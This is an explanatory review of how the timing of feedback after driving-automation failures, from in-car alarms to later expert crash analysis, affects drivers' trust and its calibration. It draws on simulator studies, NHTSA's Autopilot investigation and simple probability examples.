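# Timing of feedback after an automation failure and its effect on trust

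## What is trust revision, and when can feedback reach the driver?

People revise their trust in an automated system as they learn how well it works, and they learn a good deal from its failures. A driver whose car fails to hold its lane may hear an alarm as it happens, try to work out what went wrong straight afterwards, or learn the cause weeks or months later from experts who have read the car's recorded data. Researchers study whether the timing of this feedback affects how much people revise their trust, and whether they end up trusting the system about as much as it deserves. No known experiment directly compares alarms, drivers' own reflection and later expert analysis, so the evidence comes from related work on simulated driving, robots that apologise, feedback after a drive, and crash investigation.

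### Trust, reliance and calibration

Researchers in this field usually define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The definition comes from Lee and See's review, *Trust in automation* (2004). The agent may be a person or a machine. Reliance is what somebody then does with the machine, such as leaving it switched on or no longer watching it.

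Trust influences whether a driver relies on automation but does not determine it. A driver may trust a system and still steer by hand because switching it on takes too much effort, and people with little confidence in their own skill are more inclined to hand over control. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications on adjusting people's trust and note that most studies do not explicitly separate trust from reliance. The difference matters after a failure because a commuter who keeps the system on may have lost trust in it but be too tired to steer through traffic.

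Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and it may lead to misuse. Distrust is trust that falls short of them, and it may lead people to leave a good system unused. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and temporal specificity, which is how quickly it follows changes in capability over time. A driver who trusts a car equally on a dry motorway and on a wet bend has poor resolution, even if the average level of trust is about right. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Trust in automated vehicles* that driving experience should be measured by the number of distinct situations encountered rather than by hours or kilometres, so a driver who has spent months on the same straight road is still a novice elsewhere.

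Trust revision is a change in trust, up or down, in response to new evidence about the system. A large revision can be wrong. For example, if a driver whose trust was well calibrated causes a near miss and blames the car, the resulting drop in trust makes calibration worse. We can therefore learn little from the size of a revision until we know what really happened.

### Who has to watch the road

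How much a driver needs to know about failures depends on what the automation leaves them to do. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (full automation). A Level 1 feature assists with either speed or steering, and a Level 2 feature assists with both together. At both levels the human is still driving and must supervise throughout. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes the Level 2 driver's role as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver may stop watching the road, but must resume control when the system issues a takeover request. Levels 4 and 5 do not depend on anyone taking over.

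The SAE level describes the feature in use at that moment, not the vehicle, and the role expected of the driver. Under the SAE definitions, someone who ignores the road while using Level 1 cruise control is negligent but is still the driver.

Feedback about failures therefore matters most at Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for spotting failures, and there may be no signal. For Level 3, *The more you know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes system limitations from malfunctions. A limitation is a road or condition outside the system's design, which the car can detect as it approaches and announce with a takeover request. A malfunction is a sudden error in conditions where the system should work. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car industry's trade association, acknowledges in its explainer *Level 3 Automated Driving* that in rare cases, such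 as a mechanical failure, the driver may have to take over without a request. A failure that the system does not announce is called a silent failure.

The supervised levels will remain in use for now. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that carmakers are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. SAE International's scheme has no such level. Such a car may drive smoothly for months while its owner keeps the full duty to supervise, which builds trust but teaches the owner little about where the system fails.

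### A car that drifts out of its lane

In a car with a Level 2 system, adaptive cruise control maintains the speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring steers. Suppose the driver is resting a hand on the wheel when the car drifts over the lane line on a long bend, and the driver pulls it back. The camera may have lost the lane markings, causing the steering assistance to stop. Or the weight of the hand may have turned the wheel just enough to trigger the manual override, which switched off lane centring but left cruise control running at the same speed. The two causes feel much alike to the driver.

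Accidental overrides happen on real roads. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) presents the crash analysis from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a steering feature called Autosteer. NHTSA staff examined 446 crashes in detail. In 55 of them, the driver appeared to have switched Autosteer off by moving the wheel, without intending to or without knowing it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of those 55, the crash happened less than five seconds after the override. The staff found 56 more such crashes in a further 510 reports.

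NHTSA's analysts named the combination of disengaged drivers and Autopilot's design as the key contributor. They noted that other makers' systems suspended lane centring while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically. The agency's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which amounts to overtrust.

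A switch-off can't always be attributed to just the driver or just the system. A driver used to a car that resumes lane centring by itself could reasonably expect the next car to do the same. An automation failure is an event in which the system does not do what its user could reasonably expect, so a silent switch-off might qualify even when the driver triggered it. It is still useful to consider the simpler case, in which either the driver or the system caused the switch-off and the driver cannot tell which.

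### Four timescales of feedback

Donmez, Boyle and Lee (2009), in *Designing Feedback to Mitigate Distraction*, classify feedback to drivers by its delay. Concurrent feedback arrives within milliseconds and delayed feedback within seconds. Retrospective feedback comes minutes or hours later, after the trip, and cumulative feedback covers days, weeks or months. They argue that as the delay grows, the purpose shifts from correcting the current manoeuvre to changing how people drive in future. They studied distraction by phones and in-car displays, so the feedback concerned the driver's errors rather than the car's, and they acknowledge that many of their claims rest on theory because few experiments existed. Their timescales work well for classifying messages about automation failures, but their predictions about what each kind of feedback achieves would need separate tests.

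Concurrent feedback, such as an alarm that sounds as the tyre meets the lane line, is the only kind that can still prevent the crash. But it adds to the driver's load at the worst moment, people learn to ignore it after false alarms, and those who come to depend on it may be helpless when it fails. The system has time to give a warning and perhaps an instruction to steer, but hardly any time to explain why.

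Delaying a message by a few seconds reduces the load on the driver. Donmez and colleagues cite trials of CarCoach, an experimental in-car tutor, in which undistracted drivers did better when advice about their acceleration came just after the manoeuvre instead of during it. There was no group without feedback, so we can't tell whether either timing was better than no feedback. But a drifting car leaves little time to wait. By NHTSA's figures, a message five seconds after the override would have come too late in 43 of the 55 crashes.

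Self-questioning begins in those same seconds, once the car is back in its lane, and may continue well after the driver has parked. It fits awkwardly on a scale of feedback, because Donmez and colleagues define feedback as information provided to the driver about the state of driver and vehicle, and a driver who wonders "was that me?" is given no such information. The driver must judge the cause, or make an attribution, using only what they happened to notice, such as the feel of the wheel or a symbol that had gone from the display.

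After the trip, there is time for a display or an app to explain what happened. It could show whether the steering assistance dropped out before or after the driver's hand moved, and connect the event with an earlier one on the same road. Experimenters have tried this kind of feedback after drives and simulated missions, with mixed success. However, drivers may have forgotten the event by the time they receive the feedback. Donmez and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers forget about 80 per cent of their near-accidents within two weeks.

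Expert analysis of recorded data usually reaches the driver even later. Its delay is similar to that of cumulative feedback, but Donmez and colleagues use that term for a summary of many trips that shows a driver's habits, while a crash investigator's findings concern a single event. They are retrospective feedback with an unusually long delay, in the wider sense of "retrospective" that includes anything a driver learns after the drive has ended.

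The chapter also suggests combining the timescales. A driver may fail to connect a message that arrives months later with the incident it describes. An alarm that marks the moment and a note at the end of the trip that strengthens the memory could help the driver make that connection. Nobody had tested this when Donmez and colleagues wrote, but it implies that an expert report may affect a driver who heard an alarm differently from one whose car drifted without an alarm.

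### What changes along with the delay

When an experimenter delays a message, other things usually change too, most obviously the time between the message and the driver's next decision to rely on the system. Suppose the car drifts on a Friday evening and the driver next uses lane centring on Monday morning. An explanation on Friday comes right after the failure but three days before the next decision. If it comes on Monday instead, as the driver reaches for the button, it is three days after the failure but just before the decision. If Monday's explanation works better, the reason may be its closeness to the decision rather than the long delay. An expert report two months later can come long after the failure and also too late for the next decision, since a daily commuter will by then have decided dozens of times whether to switch the system on.

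The source and content of feedback also tend to change with its timing. Donmez and colleagues divide feedback on errors into flagging the error, directing the driver how to correct it, and explaining the misconception behind it. They would give flags and directions during the drive and leave explanations until afterwards. This is sensible design, but it makes the effect of timing hard to separate from the effect of content. An alarm is a brief flag from a machine, while an expert report is a long explanation from people who have a professional reputation and access to the data. Any of these differences could lead a driver to revise their trust more after the report. To isolate timing, an experimenter would have to deliver the same words from the same sender at different moments.

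The driver's experience with the system also matters. A driver whose automation fails on the second day of ownership has almost nothing to weigh against the failure, while one in the second year has hundreds of uneventful drives. Lee and See report that when automation starts out unreliable and then improves, people trust and use it less than its improved performance would warrant. Trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines. People can also forget what they learned in advance. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Beggiato and others in which 15 drivers read the manual for an adaptive cruise control and then drove with it ten times over two months. Their trust climbed steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth, but their understanding of the system no longer included limitations they had read about and never met on the road. A study that gives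 prompt feedback after failures early in ownership and delayed feedback after later failures could not separate the effect of the delay from that of the driver's experience.

### What an ideal reasoner would do

It helps to know how much timing ought to matter. Imagine a driver who remembers every drive, believes accurate reports and updates by the rules of probability. The driver wants to estimate the system's reliability, meaning the chance that lane centring gets through a drive without failing, and begins with no opinion, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* successes and *f* failures the best estimate is

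(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

The uniform starting point works like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Suppose the car completes 19 drives without trouble, then drifts out of its lane on the twentieth because the system failed. A driver who counts the failure arrives at an estimate of 20/22. A driver who blames their own steering excludes that drive and arrives at 20/21. Both complete 40 more drives without trouble, and then investigators report that the lane centring had failed on the twentieth.

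| Point in time | Driver who counts the failure at once | Driver who first blames their own hand |
|---|---|---|
| After 20 drives | 20/22 = 0.909 | 20/21 = 0.952 |
| After 40 more clean drives | 60/62 = 0.968 | 60/61 = 0.984 |
| After the investigators' report | 60/62 = 0.968 | 60/62 = 0.968 |

After the late report, the second driver has the same belief as the first. The formula uses only the totals, so the timing of the report doesn't affect the result.

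The delay before feedback still adds risk. Straight after the drift, the first driver, who counts the failure, puts the chance of failure on the next drive at 9.1 per cent. The second, who blames their own hand, puts it at 4.8 per cent. After 40 more drives the figures are 3.2 and 1.6 per cent, and throughout this period the second driver's estimate is about half what it should be. If each driver starts glancing at a phone once their estimate falls below 5 per cent, the second starts on the very next trip and the first only after 19 more clean drives. A report two months later corrects the second driver's belief, but by then the driver has already made trips with nobody watching the road.

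If a driver thinks the two causes are equally likely after the drift, the estimate falls midway, at 0.931. The 40 clean drives that follow are evidence about the cause of the drift as well as the system's reliability, since such a run is more probable if the system never failed. By the end of the run, an ideal reasoner would have lowered the probability that the system was to blame from 50 per cent to about 26 per cent. This inference is sound, but because the system was in fact to blame, it leads away from the truth until the report arrives.

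This calculation is too simple for a real car in three ways. It treats every drive as an equally good test, but Walker and colleagues' point about situations implies that a driver would learn little about bends from 40 clean runs on a straight road. It also describes a belief about reliability, whereas trust is an attitude based on such beliefs. Finally, correct arithmetic does not guarantee calibration, because after 20 drives with one failure, a 95 per cent range for the true reliability still runs from about 0.76 to 0.99.

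Researchers use the same mathematics to describe how people actually behave. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, the family of curves behind the formula above, and gives good and bad experiences separate weights, so that one failure can outweigh several successes. As long as these weights stay fixed, timing still doesn't matter, because the model adds up totals and a failure counted late adds as much as one counted on the day. A later model, *TIP* (2023), includes second-hand evidence by having people update their trust in a robot partly on a teammate's reports. It assumes that these reports are truthful, much as the ideal driver assumes that the investigators are right.

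If timing has a lasting effect on real drivers, then, the cause must be something that the ideal reasoner lacks or that the example held fixed. Attention is one candidate, since a driver busy steering back into the lane may not register what an alarm meant, and may never open a report that arrives in the post. Memory is another, because a finding about a drift in March is of little use to a driver who has forgotten the drift. Drivers may also become less willing to revise their first explanation over time, so one who settled on "my hand slipped" may resist a correction that the ideal driver accepts at once.

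Changed exposure, by contrast, would affect even a perfect reasoner. Both drivers in the example kept using the system. Suppose instead that the one who counted the failure switched lane centring off for good. That driver's estimate stays at 0.909, while the driver who blamed their own hand drives on, reads the report and settles at 0.968. They now hold different beliefs after the same failure and the same facts, because the early news led the first driver to stop using the system, and so to stop seeing how it performed. Lee and See describe a general loop in which people do not use a system they distrust and so have little chance to see it work. Lane centring is especially prone to this because nobody can watch it steer while it is off. The loop also runs the other way, because people monitor a highly trusted system less often. A driver who wrongly took the blame may therefore miss the next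 small drift and count that drive as a success.

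## How does trust change after a failure when nothing is explained?

A driver who hears no alarm and reads no report still learns about the system from the failure itself and from every uneventful kilometre afterwards. In most experiments, trust falls at once and returns within minutes if the system works again. If trust has returned after an apology and ten minutes of good driving, the apology may have had no effect. Researchers who test an alarm, an apology or an expert finding therefore have to compare its effect with how trust changes without it.

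### Simulated process plants

In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) asked people to run a simulated pasteurization plant over a series of trials. The operators could use automatic controllers or do the work by hand, and the plant sometimes developed faults. Trust dropped when a fault occurred and recovered gradually over the next trials. Lee and Moray fitted an equation in which trust on each trial depended partly on trust on the previous trial, as well as on the plant's performance and any faults. Recovery is gradual because part of the loss carries over from one trial to the next. If 60 per cent carried over each time, for example, 22 per cent of the original loss would remain after three trials and 8 per cent after five.

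Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used a similar simulation. Any sign of incompetence in an automatic component lowered trust, even when the plant's overall performance did not suffer. Distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component but not to separate components. The more operators trusted a component, the less closely they watched it.

Driving studies have since confirmed both the drop and the recovery, but they disagree about how gradual the recovery is.

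### Malfunctions in a simulated car

In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues tested both limitations and malfunctions. In their first study, 31 people sat in a simulated Level 3 car on a motorway and played Tetris on a tablet. The experimenters paused the simulation after each of seven automatic overtakes and asked them to rate their trust from 1 to 7. For 16 of the drivers, the car malfunctioned about halfway through. It gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the roadside without giving a reason.

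The second study had 47 people in four groups of 11 to 13. Two groups learned beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. If there was a malfunction, it came between the third and fourth ratings.

| Group | Third rating | Fourth rating | Fifth rating | Last rating in the drive |
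|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Study 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Study 2, malfunction, no reason given | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Study 2, malfunction, reason given beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

In the first study, drivers' trust fell by about 0.6 of a point after the malfunction and recovered by the next rating. Trust also fell slightly in the group without a malfunction, so some of the drop may come from the questionnaire, which was longer at the fourth rating. The two groups did not differ significantly by the end, but the study had too few drivers to rule out a lasting loss of nearly half a point.

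Takeover requests had a smaller effect. The first one lowered average trust from 5.52 to 5.28, but trust was back at 5.52 by the next rating. After another request at the end of the drive, trust fell and did not recover, whether or not the driver had seen a malfunction. The drivers had only one more short period of automated driving before the last rating, so the loss may have been lasting, or the study may have ended before trust could recover.

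Drivers who knew the reason in advance showed no significant drop in trust after the malfunction, and the information had not made them less trusting before the drive. This evidence is promising but thin, because the groups had only 11 and 12 people, and a significant drop in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ. In the first study, everyone had already experienced an unexplained malfunction during practice, and trust still fell when it happened again. Knowing the cause may therefore have mattered more than having seen the car stop, although this compares people across two experiments.

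### Trust and watching the road

In those studies the car stopped safely. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested a more alarming failure and also recorded what drivers did. Its 40 participants, who had little or no experience of automated driving, made three 15-minute motorway drives in a simulated Level 3 car and could watch YouTube on a tablet. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, visibility was poor, the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and drivers were threatened with losing half their pay for bad driving. In the third, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, near the start of the drive for half the drivers and near the end for the others.

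Drivers trusted the automation less in the risky drive than in the sunny one, with average ratings of 3.77 and 5.72 out of 7. They also took over manually more often, 3.3 times on average compared with 1.3, and spent 27 per cent of the time looking at the videos, down from 42 per cent. Everyone made the two drives in the same order, but people usually come to trust automation more as they use it, so the order is unlikely to explain the fall. The slight swerves complicate the result, because they are evidence of a worse system as well as of a more dangerous road.

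The experimenters asked the 20 drivers whose car swerved early to rate their trust 10 and 90 seconds after each event. Trust fell immediately after the first swerve. It was already rising 10 seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising over the next two ratings until it had fully recovered. Recovery therefore took longer than the drop, as in the process plants.

Drivers looked at the road more when the car swerved and went back to their videos about as quickly, so monitoring did not show the same lag as trust. Ebinger and colleagues can't tell whether attention recovers faster than trust, partly because they measured attention in one-minute blocks that did not line up with each swerve. They treat the period of low trust as a drawback, since drivers miss the benefits of automation until their trust recovers. But a driver who doesn't know why the car swerved has good reason to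 stay wary, and by the end of the drive the drivers in this study were watching the road no more than at the beginning.

### Do early or late failures do more harm?

Experiments disagree about whether early or late failures damage trust more, partly because researchers asked about trust at different times. Ebinger and colleagues describe two studies of automation outside driving. One used a questionnaire after the session and found that late failures did more damage. The other added up the changes in trust that people reported during the session and found that early failures did more damage.

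Both results could arise even if people reacted to every failure in the same way. Suppose someone gives ten ratings, normally answers 6, and after a failure answers 3, then 4, then 5, then 6 again. If the failure comes just before the second rating, the final rating is 6 and the total is 54. If it comes just before the tenth, the final rating is 3 and the total is 57. A researcher who looks only at the final rating will conclude that late failures are worse, while one who looks at the total will conclude that early failures are worse.

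In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people 14 images with an AI system's classifications. One false alarm appeared at the beginning, at the end, at a random point or not at all. They conclude that the timing and severity of an error both shape trust, and warn that designers could exploit this by arranging for a system to end with good performance. But the study has the same difficulty, because participants rated their trust only after the last image. Those who saw the error first had 13 correct answers in which to regain trust, while those who saw it last had none.

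Ebinger and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each driver's ratings just before and after the failure. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant. The drops varied so much between drivers that the study could have missed a real difference of ten percentage points or more. The early failure also came about two minutes into the third drive, when drivers had already spent half an hour with the automation. The experimenters told them that each drive used a different version of the system, but this may not have made them feel like beginners again.

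*Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* (Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues, 2022) put the failure much closer to the start of people's experience. After five minutes of training, 61 drivers took a 35-minute motorway trip in a simulated Level 4 car. For about half of them, the lane markings disappeared one minute into the trip, and the car zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres until it detected them again. For the rest, the same failure came near the end. In between, the car handled roadworks, a slow lorry and a deer, and every trip finished with an unplanned takeover request.

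The late zigzag, if anything, caused the larger immediate drop in trust. On a scale from 0 to 100, trust fell about 26 points below its level in normal driving, compared with 17 for the early zigzag. The early failure seemed to do its harm by limiting how much trust grew afterwards. Drivers who had seen it trusted the car more at the next rating, six minutes later, but their trust then stopped growing. Among drivers whose status display was accurate, those with a late failure gave ratings nearly 8 points higher throughout than those with an early one.

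That last figure overstates the effect of timing, because most of those ratings came before the late group had seen a failure. The questionnaire after the trip is a fairer test because everyone had experienced the same events by then. Manchon and colleagues divided the drivers by initial trust and type of display, which gives four comparisons between early and late failures. Median trust was higher after a late failure in three of them and one point lower in the other. These groups had only seven to nine people each, but the results don't support the idea that the most recent failure harms trust the most.

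The driving results are consistent with each other if timing has little effect on how far trust drops, but a failure that comes before any good experience slows the growth of trust afterwards. This fits Lee and See's review, which found that people undertrust automation that starts badly and then improves. Timing may also affect reliance. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) tested periods of low reliability at different points in a robot's run. The drops in reliability affected how much people trusted the robot, and how often and when they switched between its control modes.

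### A status display that is sometimes wrong

Manchon and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the car's status display. A strip of light around the cockpit was green in normal automated driving, orange when the car detected a problem it could handle and red for a takeover request. The light was always right for about half of the drivers. The others saw four false orange alerts on quiet stretches of road, and their light stayed green when the car braked for the lorry and the deer.

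The false alerts lowered drivers' ratings of how well they understood the car by 16 to 25 points, but trust showed no reliable change. Drivers looked at the road more when the light turned orange, even when nothing was there. In interviews afterwards, they often claimed to have understood the alerts, for example by supposing that the car had noticed something they had missed. Manchon and colleagues conclude that a car's performance shapes trust far more than its feedback does. Their display used a colour, a symbol and a sound but never gave the cause of an alert, so the conclusion may not extend to messages that explain a failure.

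### Calibration or forgetting?

When trust returns after a failure, drivers may have correctly concluded that the system is working again, or they may have stopped taking the failure into account. The ideal reasoner described earlier never discards a failure and would put the car's reliability at 7/9 (0.78) after six successful overtakes and one malfunction, compared with 8/9 (0.89) after seven successes. In the first study by Kraus and colleagues, drivers who had seen the malfunction ended up trusting the car as much as those who had not.

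This doesn't prove that drivers forgot the malfunction, because the car dealt with it by stopping safely, which could reassure a sensible driver. There is also a hint that drivers remembered it. In the second study, people who had seen an unexplained malfunction gave an average rating of 5.96 at the end of the drive, but only 5.45 in the overall evaluation that followed. In the other three groups, the rating fell by less than 0.2. Kraus and colleagues did not test this difference, and the overall evaluation used a longer set of questions. Still, ratings during a drive may mostly reflect how the car is doing at that moment, while later ratings may also reflect the failure.

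A better test varies how reliable the system really is. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, did this with 42 students who watched videos of a simulated automated car. The first ten videos showed only successes or only failures, and in the next 20 the car succeeded 95, 80 or 70 per cent of the time. Reported trust came to match the car's accuracy within about two videos after a run of successes and four after a run of failures. The students' choices about taking over depended on the first ten videos rather than on the car's current accuracy. Someone's trust can therefore look well calibrated on a questionnaire while their reliance is not, though these students were in no danger and never drove.

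Trust can also recover when it should not. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's trust in a robot that helps with bathing fell once it began to make errors, then returned almost to its starting level while the errors continued. They may have regarded the errors as minor. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), a virtual-reality study, likewise reports that people's responses to changes in a robot's reliability differ from what the probabilities would predict.

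In other cases recovery is reasonable. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, asked 326 people to bet two dollars on either a robot arm putting a bottle in the bin or a coin toss. Confidence in the robot, on a scale from −5 to 5, fell by 3.4 points after a video of it failing to grip the bottle. Confidence recovered after videos of it succeeding, without any apology or explanation from the robot. After one failure and two successes, the ideal reasoner would estimate the robot's chance of success at 3/5, so the robot was a better bet than the coin.

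The same experiment showed that a failure's effect on confidence depends heavily on whether people notice it. When the robot threw away a reusable flask instead of the bottle, 42 per cent of viewers thought it had succeeded, and average confidence hardly changed. Similarly, a driver who doesn't notice a silent failure has no reason to revise their trust.

Repeated failures are harder to overlook. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 drivers four short simulated trips, and on every trip the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. Before the trips, 74 per cent agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle. Afterwards, only 28 per cent did. This loss of trust might not have lasted, because the drivers had no fault-free trip in which to recover it. They were right to trust this car less, but the question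 was about automated vehicles in general, and four trips in one faulty car are weak evidence about others.

Even if trust returns to the right overall level, an unexplained failure can leave a driver with poor resolution. Most of the drivers in the zigzagging car did not understand what had happened and were surprised to learn that the car needed lane markings to steer. After the car had driven well for some minutes, they might trust it about the right amount on average, but they would have no reason to trust it less on the next road with worn lane markings.

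## Do alarms during a failure change trust or only the driver's reaction?

The drivers in the zigzagging car had no way of knowing that it could no longer detect the lane markings. A clear alarm at that moment might have changed both what they did and what they concluded about the car. In experiments, alarms strongly affect how drivers react. The effect on trust is less certain and seems to depend partly on what researchers ask and when.

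### What an alarm does

Suppose the car that drifts out of its lane sounds a chime as its lane centring switches off. The chime draws the driver's attention back to the road, then prompts them to steer because they have learned to respond to it that way. These two effects matter for only a few seconds. The chime may also have a longer effect, because it is evidence that the system detected its own limit. The driver learns that lane centring can fail, but also that the car can warn them when it does.

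The ideal reasoner described earlier would treat these two lessons separately. After 19 clean drives and one failure, it put the chance of failure on the next drive at 9.1 per cent. Suppose it uses the same formula to estimate how likely an alarm is to sound when the car fails, again starting with no opinion. One failure with an alarm raises that estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, while one without an alarm lowers it to 1/3. The chance that the driver will have to take over on the next drive is 9.1 per cent in both cases, but the chance of a failure without an alarm is about 3 per cent if the first failure came with one and 6 per cent if it didn't.

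An alarm should therefore make drivers more confident that the car will warn them, but no more confident in its steering. A study whose questionnaire mixes these two kinds of confidence could find a large effect on trust or almost none, depending on the wording.

Alarms can also damage trust. A chime that sometimes sounds on a clear road is a less reliable sign that something is wrong. One that sounds after the driver has started to brake adds no useful information and shows that the driver noticed the danger before the car detected it. Even a correct and timely alarm may lower trust if it reveals a failure that the driver would otherwise have missed.

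### One hazard in seven drives

Mishler (2019), in *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, compared a takeover request with a silent failure. In the study, 122 students made seven short drives in a simulated car that steered, braked and avoided obstacles by itself. They kept their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and had practised one takeover beforehand. At the end of the fourth drive, a construction site blocked the lane. For 38 drivers, the car changed lanes without help. For 42, it beeped three times about six seconds before it would have hit the site. For the other 42, it carried on towards the site without any signal.

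With the beeps, 98 per cent of drivers avoided a crash, compared with 38 per cent of those who had no warning. Among the drivers who avoided a crash, those who heard the beeps reacted after 3.2 seconds on average and the others after 4.05 seconds. This gap understates the benefit because it leaves out everyone who reacted too late.

Drivers rated their trust after every drive. Trust rose over the first three drives, then fell in the two groups whose car had failed to deal with the construction site. The fall looked somewhat larger after the silent failure, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.229). Trust recovered slowly in both groups over the last three drives, and their ratings were almost the same across the fourth to seventh drives. Both groups trusted the car less than the drivers whose car had changed lanes by itself.

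The alarm may still have affected trust. Mishler tested whether the two groups' trust was equivalent after the fourth drive and could not establish that it was. The study also had only about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect of error type, according to a calculation made before the experiment, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the result is surprising, because 26 of the 42 drivers without a warning crashed and only one of the 42 with a warning did. If crashing in a simulator lowers trust, the two groups' trust should have differed widely.

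One explanation is that drivers saw the takeover request as a failure. Under the SAE definitions, a car that requests a takeover at its limit is working as designed. But this car had already handled merging traffic and pedestrians, so its drivers could reasonably have expected it to steer round a construction site, and the beeps didn't indicate why it couldn't. Mishler suggests that a request might instead help repair trust, since it amounts to an admission that the car needs help, but any such benefit was too small to detect in this experiment.

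*The Rise, Fall, and Repair of Trust for Automated Driving Systems*, a conference abstract by Mishler and Chen (2020), describes the same seven drives and the same three responses, and almost certainly reports the same experiment. Their 2023 journal article may also report it, so these publications should not be counted as independent confirmations.

### When the same driver meets both kinds of failure

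Correa-Jullian and colleagues found that drivers reported more trust after trips with a warning. In two of their four simulated trips, a message telling the driver to brake appeared on the central screen once the car was less than five seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. In the other two, the car followed just as closely but no message appeared. Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after the trips with a warning and 3.90 after those without. The difference was just over a point in light traffic and about half a point in heavy traffic.

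The study's design may explain part of the disagreement with Mishler. Each driver experienced failures both with and without a warning, so a driver who had seen the warning on one trip may have treated its absence on the next as a second fault. Mishler's drivers experienced only one kind of failure, so they had nothing to compare it with.

The studies also asked drivers different questions. Correa-Jullian and colleagues averaged drivers' ratings of how well they could understand the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy they found it. A warning makes a car easier to understand, so it could raise the average even if drivers found the car no more trustworthy. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also asked about the trip that had just ended. Mishler told drivers to rate the system as a whole, including all the drives so far, so three good drives may have weakened the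 effect of a bad one on their ratings.

Both results are therefore consistent with alarms improving how people judge a particular failure but having little effect on their trust in the system. Trust in automated driving also fell sharply over the four trips, even though half of the failures came with a warning. Without a group that was warned every time, it isn't possible to tell how much of that loss the warnings prevented.

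### A message that changed behaviour but not trust

Drivers may also change how they use a car without reporting less trust in it. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) asked 38 people to do a word search while a simulated Level 3 car drove them along a motorway. On one trip, the car's displays failed to show the indicator lights when the car overtook. On another, a ransomware message appeared on the screen with the driver's name and a demand for £200 in Bitcoin. A third trip had no failure. The car drove equally well on all three trips and never issued a takeover request.

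Situational trust, meaning trust in the car under the conditions of that trip, did not differ significantly between the three trips. But only 24 drivers went back to the word search after the ransomware message, compared with 32 after the indicator failure. Nine took manual control after the message and six after the indicator failure, not a significant difference. The change in behaviour, which Payre and colleagues call a fall in "objective trust", is better described as a change in reliance, because the drivers' reported trust did not fall with it.

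After both failures, drivers who left the automation on reported more trust than those who took over. They may have trusted the car more from the start, or taking over on a busy motorway may have unsettled those who did it and lowered the ratings they gave after the trip. Taking over did not mean that a driver had noticed the fault, since only one of the six who took control after the indicator failure reported noticing that the lights were missing.

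These results apply only partly to takeover requests. The ransomware message attracted attention, but it did not indicate that the car had detected a limit in its own driving or tell the driver what to do. One driver took over after seeing it and crashed about four seconds after it appeared, although the automation was working properly. An alarming message without clear instructions can evidently provoke an unnecessary and dangerous reaction.

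### How early should the alarm come?

Research on alarm timing began with forward collision warnings, which alert drivers who are about to hit the vehicle ahead. In *The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*, Abe and Richardson compared early, middle and late alarms in a simulator. Drivers responded fastest to early alarms and trusted late alarms less than early or middle ones.

A second simulator study, *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005), found that the alarm's promptness affected trust more than its actual benefit to braking did. Drivers expected the alarm to sound before they braked, and their trust dropped substantially when it sounded afterwards. Whether the alarm sounds before the driver brakes is a poor guide to its value, because a driver who is watching the road will often brake first, and the same alarm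 could still prevent a crash when the driver is looking elsewhere.

Early alarms can increase drivers' trust but also make them dependent on the alarm, which is dangerous if it sometimes fails. In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems*, Abe and Richardson (2006) tested how drivers responded when the system malfunctioned. Drivers who had experienced early alarms tended to respond to a false one, and they reacted late in a critical situation when the alarm failed to sound. Those who had experienced late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false alarm, and a missing alarm did not affect them.

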